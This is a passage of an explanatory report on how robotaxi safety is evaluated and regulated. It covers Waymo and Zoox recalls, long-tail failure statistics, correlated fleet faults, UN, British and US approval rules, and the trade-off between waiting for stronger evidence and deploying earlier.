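In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it. The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, and about a year has passed since, so this does not prove that the update failed. But a complete fix should have left almost no incidents. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays and police don't see every violation.

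### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down. The flood swept it into a creek, and crews took four days to recover it. As in Tempe, the sensors had detected the hazard, so the car would have passed a test of detection alone.

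That day Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive in bad weather, in effect narrowing their operational design domain, because it did not yet have software that could handle the situation. It might have acted earlier, since crews had already pulled another empty Waymo from high water in San Antonio on April 4, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). The restrictions were probably not enough. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

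### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried twice to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones, and neither attempt fully worked. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says its cars entered such zones six times in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day. The cars had driven past signs saying the ramps were closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to help the cars recognise and respond to closures.

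On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It paused freeway service, and in June it released software that recognises construction zones better and slows down in them. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

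*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recorded eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. That makes at least 24 since April. None caused a collision or injury. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo soon stopped freeway service in other states too.

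The DMV also cited an incident in which a Waymo tried to overtake police conducting a traffic break. In this manoeuvre, patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, for example while a crew clears debris. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break but slowing down anyway, because he could see police cars swerving in front of him with their lights on.

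A separate Waymo recall in November concerned police directing traffic by hand. One car had followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed a software update for this on November 6.

### Smoke

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its fleet after a single event. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard and tried to steer away. It reversed with help from a remote worker, and firefighters put out traffic cones only afterwards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Without cones, a car that relies partly on them to recognise an emergency scene would have had less information.

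Zoox found no similar event in its records and released updated software on July 15. A week before the recall, the head of NHTSA warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, as Reuters reported in *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### The long tail

*The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (Koopman, 2018) described the wider problem five years before the Cruise crash. Developers often test a vehicle by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the fault and driving again. This works well if a few kinds of surprise cause most of the danger, but badly if there are very many kinds, each extremely rare, which engineers call a long or heavy tail.

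In lectures, Koopman illustrates this with two imaginary cars. Both meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles on average, and their developers test each for a billion miles:

- The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The developers see each kind about ten times and can fix them all.
- The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The developers see about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. Fixing them removes only 1 percent of the danger, so the car now drives 1.01 million miles between surprises.

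The two cars would have had about the same number of surprises in testing. To tell the cars apart, the developers need to know how often each kind of surprise occurred.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The statistician I. J. Good published a way to do this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a log contains N surprises, and N₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

probability that the next surprise is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N

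Suppose a company has logged 1,000 surprises, and 120 of them are each the only example of their kind. The estimate is 120/1,000, or 12 percent.

This works because a surprise picked at random from the log has a 120 in 1,000 chance of being the only one of its kind, which would make it new to someone who had seen only the other 999. The next surprise on the road should have about the same chance of being new. With 1,000 surprises, the estimate is fairly precise. If another 60 kinds appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 15 percent.

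For Koopman's first car, the estimate would be close to zero. For the second it would be about 99 percent.

If unseen kinds account for 12 percent of future surprises, fixing every kind already seen could prevent up to 88 percent, which is well worth doing. But if the 1,000 surprises occurred over 10 million miles, unseen kinds would still cause about 12 per million miles. Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week in spring 2026, and at that rate it would meet about 48 of them every week. Most might be harmless, but the formula counts all surprises equally, whether they involve a plastic bag or a fire scene.

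The result also depends on how engineers define a kind. A log with one category for construction zones would count the April and May entries as one kind, while a more detailed log would separate missed ramp signs from driving between cones. Broad categories make the estimate look better, but fixing one example may not fix the whole category. As with test miles, a log from city streets is weak evidence about a company's first months on freeways.

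School buses, floods and roadworks are familiar hazards that testers can simulate, so calling those failures "long-tail" events is too generous to the developers. The school-bus fault arose because an update changed the car's behaviour in an everyday situation, and repeating old tests on the new software might have revealed it. Koopman's argument better fits the fire without cones, the traffic break and the Cruise crash, which had unusual details.

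### Why the average crash rate stays low

These failures are compatible with Waymo's good crash record, mainly because most of them caused no crash. Waymo's recall filing lists six cases in Phoenix of its cars entering freeway construction zones, but the Arizona Daily Star found no incidents related to freeway construction there in the federal crash data. Waymo also leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers, so a crash in one of these zones would not have been included.

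Even if such crashes counted, they would hardly change the injury rate. At its spring pace, Waymo would have driven about 120 million miles between the first entry in April and the last in November, and had about 80 injury crashes. If one in ten of the 24 entries had injured someone, that would add 2.4 crashes, or 3 percent.

The effect on deaths could be much larger. If one entry in 50 killed a construction worker, the expected number of deaths would be 0.48. Human drivers would cause about 1.3 deaths over 120 million miles, so this one fault would cause more than a third as many deaths as human drivers. Both fractions are invented, but they show how a fault can barely change the injury rate and still add substantially to the expected number of deaths.

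Human drivers make these mistakes too, as the five in Austin did. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give the figures. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars were worse than people at this task.

### One fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but robotaxis with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Suppose 100 human drivers pass a construction zone in one night, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of entering it by accident. The probability that seven or more enter it is about one in 70 billion.

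Suppose 100 robotaxis pass instead, and one construction zone in 1,000 has a layout that confuses their software. The expected number of entries is still 0.1 a night, but on 999 nights out of 1,000 no cars enter, and on the other night all 100 do. The seven entries in the Bay Area on May 18 look much more like this pattern than the first.

Human drivers' errors are not fully independent, because drivers follow each other and misread the same confusing signs. But drivers don't share software, so a single update can't make thousands of them worse at stopping for school buses in the same month.

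Shared faults can also overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. A police officer can wave one confused driver out of a construction zone, but would struggle with a line of empty cars. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

### Whether fleets learn from their mistakes

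The main reply to the long-tail argument is that shared software also lets a company fix every car at once. Waymo can use one incident to improve thousands of cars, whereas a person who learns to stay behind a traffic break improves only their own driving. The school-bus case partly supports this. Waymo identified the first event through its own monitoring, updated the fleet within eight weeks, and reports no citations since March. Its problem with gates and chains also appears to be solved, since none of the later recalls in the table involves them.

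Waymo made changes after its cars entered freeway construction zones in April, and again after more entries in May, but they still entered closed lanes in the autumn. The company learned from each event, but those lessons did not cover enough of the other ways a freeway lane can be closed.

Lessons may also pass slowly between companies. In May 2025, 19 months after the Cruise crash, Zoox recalled its cars because they could lose track of a person lying right beside them and then drive off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox says a separate system would detect an impact and alert its remote staff. The cars were therefore better protected against a repeat of the Cruise crash than against driving off beside someone they had not hit.

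It is hard to check whether a fix for a rare failure has worked. Zoox had encountered a hidden fire scene like the one in June only once. If such an event happens on average once in the distance Zoox had driven by then, the fleet would have a 37 percent chance of driving that distance again without one, even with the old software. The company would have to drive three times that distance without a similar event to be 95 percent confident that the new software is better.

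A larger fleet finds faults sooner but also repeats them more often before the company fixes them. Suppose a fault appears once in 10 million miles and the company takes eight weeks to fix it after the first event, as Waymo did with school buses. At 4 million miles a week, about three more events would occur before the fix. InsideEVs reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about four and a half times as many as it recalled in November. If each car drives as far as today's do, that fleet would have its first event after about four days instead of two and a half weeks, but about 14 more would follow before the fix.

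The company can avoid most of those repeats by keeping its cars out of the situation until it has a fix. Waymo did this on freeways in May and again in November. It did not do so around schools in 2025, when the Austin school district asked it to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo agreed to the recall but kept its cars running, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

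## Approval rules for driverless vehicles, and whether evaluation is what delays them

The Austin school district could only ask Waymo to stop driving at pick-up times, because in the United States the power to keep driverless cars off particular roads lies mainly with the states. In many other countries, a national authority has to approve a vehicle design before anyone can sell it. These authorities had no global rules for fully driverless cars until 24 June 2026, when the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted the first ones.

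### Two treaties and one set of requirements

The forum voted on the same technical requirements twice, because its members belong to two different treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, countries use type approval, in which a public authority approves a design before sale and the other countries accept its decision. More than half of its 62 parties voted, all in favour, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, under which each country decides how much of a global rule to put into its own law. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve votes in favour under this agreement, including those of these three countries, the EU, Japan and the UK. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

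The regulation under the 1958 agreement, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the 62 countries, meaning at least 13, object.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems will cover cars, buses and trucks that do all of the driving for at least part of a trip. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), this includes systems that let a driver look away on a highway but need them to take over elsewhere. Lane keeping and other driver assistance remain under separate rules.

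### What the maker has to produce

The law firm Sidley describes the requirements in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), based on the draft from early 2026. A maker needs:

- a safety management system, meaning company procedures for controlling risk from development until the last car leaves the road, with regular internal and independent audits
- a description of the operational design domain, including road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic
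- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the simulations are credible
- a safety case arguing that no unreasonable risk remains
- a process for monitoring the cars in service, investigating incidents and reporting them to the authorities
- a recorder in each car that stores data relevant to safety

Under the draft, the car must also obey traffic law, respond to relevant objects and events, and not cause a collision. After a collision it must stay where it is unless someone such as a police officer directs it to move. That rule addresses the case of Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, which pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, objects that in some places someone who can direct the car may not arrive soon.

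None of these rules sets a maximum crash rate or a maximum miss rate for a detector. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests (reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

Reporting in service partly makes up for the missing numbers, because an authority can find out how an approved car performs. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants makers to report mileage along with crashes, and to state whether the car had left its domain and whether a remote worker was involved. The carmakers worry about having to report too much, because the draft counts any injury that needs "medical attention", which could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy.

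### Who judges the evidence

A manufacturer applies to one country's approval authority. That authority, or a testing organisation it designates, reviews the documents and can ask for demonstrations or more tests. Other countries then accept the result. Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities also apply to countries that only accept another country's approval, and the British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it.

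This arrangement saves a maker from proving the same thing dozens of times. But one authority's mistake can put an unsafe car on the roads of many countries, and a maker can look for an authority that is easy to satisfy.

The standard requires a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The maker decides what the second requirement means in practice. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, makers should explain how they define such a driver and apply the definition. They can compare the car with a reference driver, judge its behaviour directly, or combine approaches, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better.

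Two makers could therefore compare their vehicles with quite different drivers and both win approval. The guidance will also arrive late. Officials expect to discuss it in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). By then the regulation should have been in force for about two months.

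Consumer Reports and the carmakers' alliance both complain that the comparison with a human driver has no objective criteria, but they disagree about the remedy. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to check each safety case, because otherwise it could become paperwork in which the maker alone decides that its car is safe. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that outside reviewers would also rely on personal judgement and may lack the ability to assess these systems in complex traffic. The concern about ability is reasonable, although the carmakers have an obvious interest in raising it. Independent testers of SMIRK, a far simpler system than a robotaxi, passed a result that broke a written requirement.

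### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024 and uses nearly the same standard. The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The transport secretary authorises each type of vehicle, and a company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

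The phrase resembles one in criminal law, which defines dangerous driving as driving far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court applies that test to something a driver has already done, such as overtaking on a blind bend, whereas an approval authority has to apply the standard to millions of future trips. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone has fallen short of a careful driver on that occasion, even if its crash rate is excellent.

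The main approval scheme is not yet operating. The government that passed the Act planned to start the scheme in 2026, but the next government postponed it to late 2027. In June 2025 the new government brought the planned start of pilots for small passenger services forward to spring 2026, and Uber announced a trial in London.

### Self-certification, exemptions and permits in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and a maker that meets them can sell the car without asking NHTSA for approval. No federal standard covers how well software drives. NHTSA can order a recall, but usually only after something has gone wrong on the road.

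The UN vote does not change this. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on how the draft might affect American rules. But US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective and measurable, and a safety case depends on judgement. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

A maker needs a federal exemption if its design breaks an existing standard, for example because it has no steering wheel or mirrors. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of how 81 standards apply to such vehicles. An ordinary exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Waymo avoided needing an exemption by adding its equipment to cars with normal controls. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, and in August 2025 NHTSA granted the company an exemption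 for demonstrations.

States decide whether a car may drive on their roads without a person at the wheel, and their rules differ on permits, safety drivers and liability. In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from the DMV to drive and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge fares. In August 2023, the commission let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, and the DMV suspended the company's permits that October. In November 2026, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, also after repeated incidents. American authorities have rarely required much evidence before letting driverless cars on the road, but they have acted quickly on evidence from their driving there.

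The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would give NHTSA more authority over driverless cars and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Consumer Reports wants local officials to keep their role. In its December 2024 survey, 52 percent of adults wanted local governments to keep the power to decide whether and how these cars may operate, and 21 percent did not.

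### What each threshold requires

How much evidence a maker needs depends on how safe the vehicle must be. These mileages assume 95 percent confidence and use RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. The mileages for showing an improvement also give a car that is that much safer than human drivers about an 80 percent chance of passing.

| Threshold | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
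|---|---|---|
| No more deaths than average drivers | 275 million miles without a death | One death raises the requirement to about 435 million |
| 10 percent fewer deaths | About 51 billion miles | No fleet can drive this far before release |
| 75 percent fewer deaths | About 600 million miles | The car has to be much safer |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | The crash rate of such drivers, or a comparison in the same situations | Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover |
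| No unreasonable risk | Known hazards reduced, and an argument about unknown ones | No number shows when the work is finished |

Demonstrating a 10 percent improvement takes about 85 times as many miles as demonstrating a 75 percent one, so a lenient threshold is harder to verify, even though it is easier for a car to meet. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 150 million miles would be enough to detect a 10 percent improvement in injury crashes.

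A careful driver is a stricter standard than an average one. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, a maker would need 550 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that its car is as safe. But the half is a guess, so a maker would probably use simulation to compare its car with a model of an attentive driver, as Waymo has done. The comparison can show that the car brakes sooner when another vehicle cuts in, but not how often the car will meet a situation that neither the modellers nor the software developers thought of.

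A maker does not need to measure a crash rate to argue that its vehicle meets the standard of no unreasonable risk. The carmakers' alliance prefers this standard to a comparison with a human driver, partly because it allows for collisions that no car could avoid. The standard also covers faults such as driving into a closed freeway lane, which can be an unreasonable risk even if nobody has been hurt. But regulators and companies can disagree about which risks are reasonable, and test results cannot settle that disagreement.

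The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles include performance requirements and tests. According to the text on EUR-Lex, makers must also document the absence of unreasonable risk because these systems are so complex.

### The cost of waiting

A strict safety threshold can lead to more deaths if it keeps a safer car off the road. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which compared releasing automated cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Across hundreds of possible futures, early release saved more lives in nearly all of them in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In many of these futures, it saved over half a million more American lives in the long term.

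A simpler calculation shows where such a large number can come from. Suppose human drivers would cause 30,000 deaths a year, and automated cars take over 4 percent of driving in their first year and another 4 percent in each later year. The cars are now 10 percent safer than people, and in ten years a software update will make all of them 75 percent safer. Over 20 years:

- Releasing the cars now prevents 6,600 deaths in the first decade and 139,500 in the second.
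- Waiting ten years prevents none in the first decade and 49,500 in the second.

Early release saves about 97,000 more lives, but only 6,600 of these come from the cars that were barely better than human drivers. The rest come from having more driverless cars on the road when the better software is released.

This helps answer the objection that nobody can verify a 10 percent reduction in deaths before release. If the regulator is wrong and the early cars are 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers, they cause 6,600 additional deaths in the first decade, but early release still saves about 83,000 lives on balance. That gain depends on the cars improving as promised. If a developer's cars stay at the early level, the country has a large fleet that is more dangerous than human drivers.

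Early crashes could also turn the public against the cars. If the government withdraws them after five years and lets them return ten years later, early release prevents only about 15,000 deaths over the 20 years, while waiting prevents 49,500. Cruise's history makes such a withdrawal plausible, but Waymo has kept operating through several recalls.

Another objection, from Koopman, is that a lower average risk does not justify a car that drives negligently or moves risk from its passengers to pedestrians. Many people also want machines to do better than humans. In the December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68 percent of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars, and 3 percent wanted looser ones.

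Kalra and Groves argue persuasively that waiting for near-perfection would be a mistake. Their argument supports releasing a car whose safety nobody has measured less strongly, because they assume that the car is safer than human drivers and that its advantage will grow. A small, closely monitored service would keep much of the benefit of starting early and put fewer people at risk.

### What holds the cars back

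The Alliance for Automotive Innovation comes close to saying that evaluation is the constraint. It argues that the human-driver standard "cannot currently be quantified" and that the draft's testing rules do not define when a maker has done enough. A company cannot plan a launch without knowing when its testing will end. In the same comments, however, the Alliance blames differences between state and national rules for higher costs and delays. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher, agrees in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that differing rules have caused confusion and extra work for developers.

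UN officials have given more than one explanation for the slow progress of driverless cars. At a briefing in June 2024, they cited safety concerns and the cost of development, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared the rules, said then that regulations were normally settled before a technology reached the market, as had happened with electric cars (The Star's *UN* (2024)). Two years later, in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), he said that the new regulation would "break that deadlock" after a decade of failed predictions. If the rules were advancing faster than the cars in 2024, a lack of rules can hardly have been the main obstacle then. He also told Xinhua that technology and regulation would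 still not be enough to bring the cars into wide use.

Companies have expanded without waiting for an agreed method of evaluation. Robotaxi fleets in the United States and China more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in over two dozen cities, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 cars in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, so its fleet grew by nearly half in under a year. In American states with permissive rules, evaluation does not prevent a company from starting a service.

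The delays are longer where a car needs approval first. General Motors asked NHTSA in February 2022 for an exemption for the Cruise Origin, a robotaxi with no steering wheel. The agency still had not decided 29 months later, in July 2024, when GM set the Origin aside in favour of a car with normal controls. GM blamed regulatory uncertainty about the Origin's unusual design, but also said the other car would cost much less to build. Part of this delay came from rules written for human drivers, which is a separate problem from measuring how often the software fails. The UN forum also had to adapt such rules, on a larger scale, and its experts prepared 93 amendments to existing vehicle regulations alongside the new one.

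Some companies gave up for financial and technical reasons. When Ford closed its self-driving venture Argo AI in October 2022, its chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. These explanations are incomplete, since GM made its decision little more than a year after Cruise's crash in San Francisco, but even a perfect approval process would not by itself make robotaxis profitable.

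Liability seems less likely to be the main cause of delay. Companies in several American states have accepted it and launched anyway. Britain decided in 2024 that a company would be responsible for how an automated car drives, but still has no general approval scheme in operation.

Public consent is harder to separate from evaluation. In the Consumer Reports survey, 59 percent of adults strongly supported and another 20 percent somewhat supported a "vision test" to check that automated cars detect people and objects as well as a human driver. If these answers are sincere, better evidence of safety could make people more willing to accept the cars.

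Better evaluation would sometimes delay deployment, though. Before Waymo's cars returned to freeways in June 2026, a better test would have shown that the new software could not yet handle closed lanes, and the cars would have stayed off the freeways for longer. The software's ability was the limit in that case, and Waymo overestimated that ability because its evaluation was weak.

Evaluation probably holds back deployment most in countries that require approval first, and in places where existing crash records are weak evidence of safety, such as a city with heavy snow. In Phoenix, Waymo is more likely to be limited mainly by cost, demand and the remaining faults in its software. Regulators in London can read the same crash data as those in Arizona, so London and Phoenix must have got robotaxis at different times largely because their laws and road conditions differ.

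The UN regulation should make the causes of delay easier to tell apart. Once it takes effect, a maker can apply for an approval that many countries accept. The Korea Herald quotes Guichard as saying that a few manufacturers "are already in the starting blocks". Evaluation will be the obvious explanation for the delay if makers apply and authorities spend years arguing over whether their safety cases are good enough, but cost or capability will be a better explanation if few makers apply.
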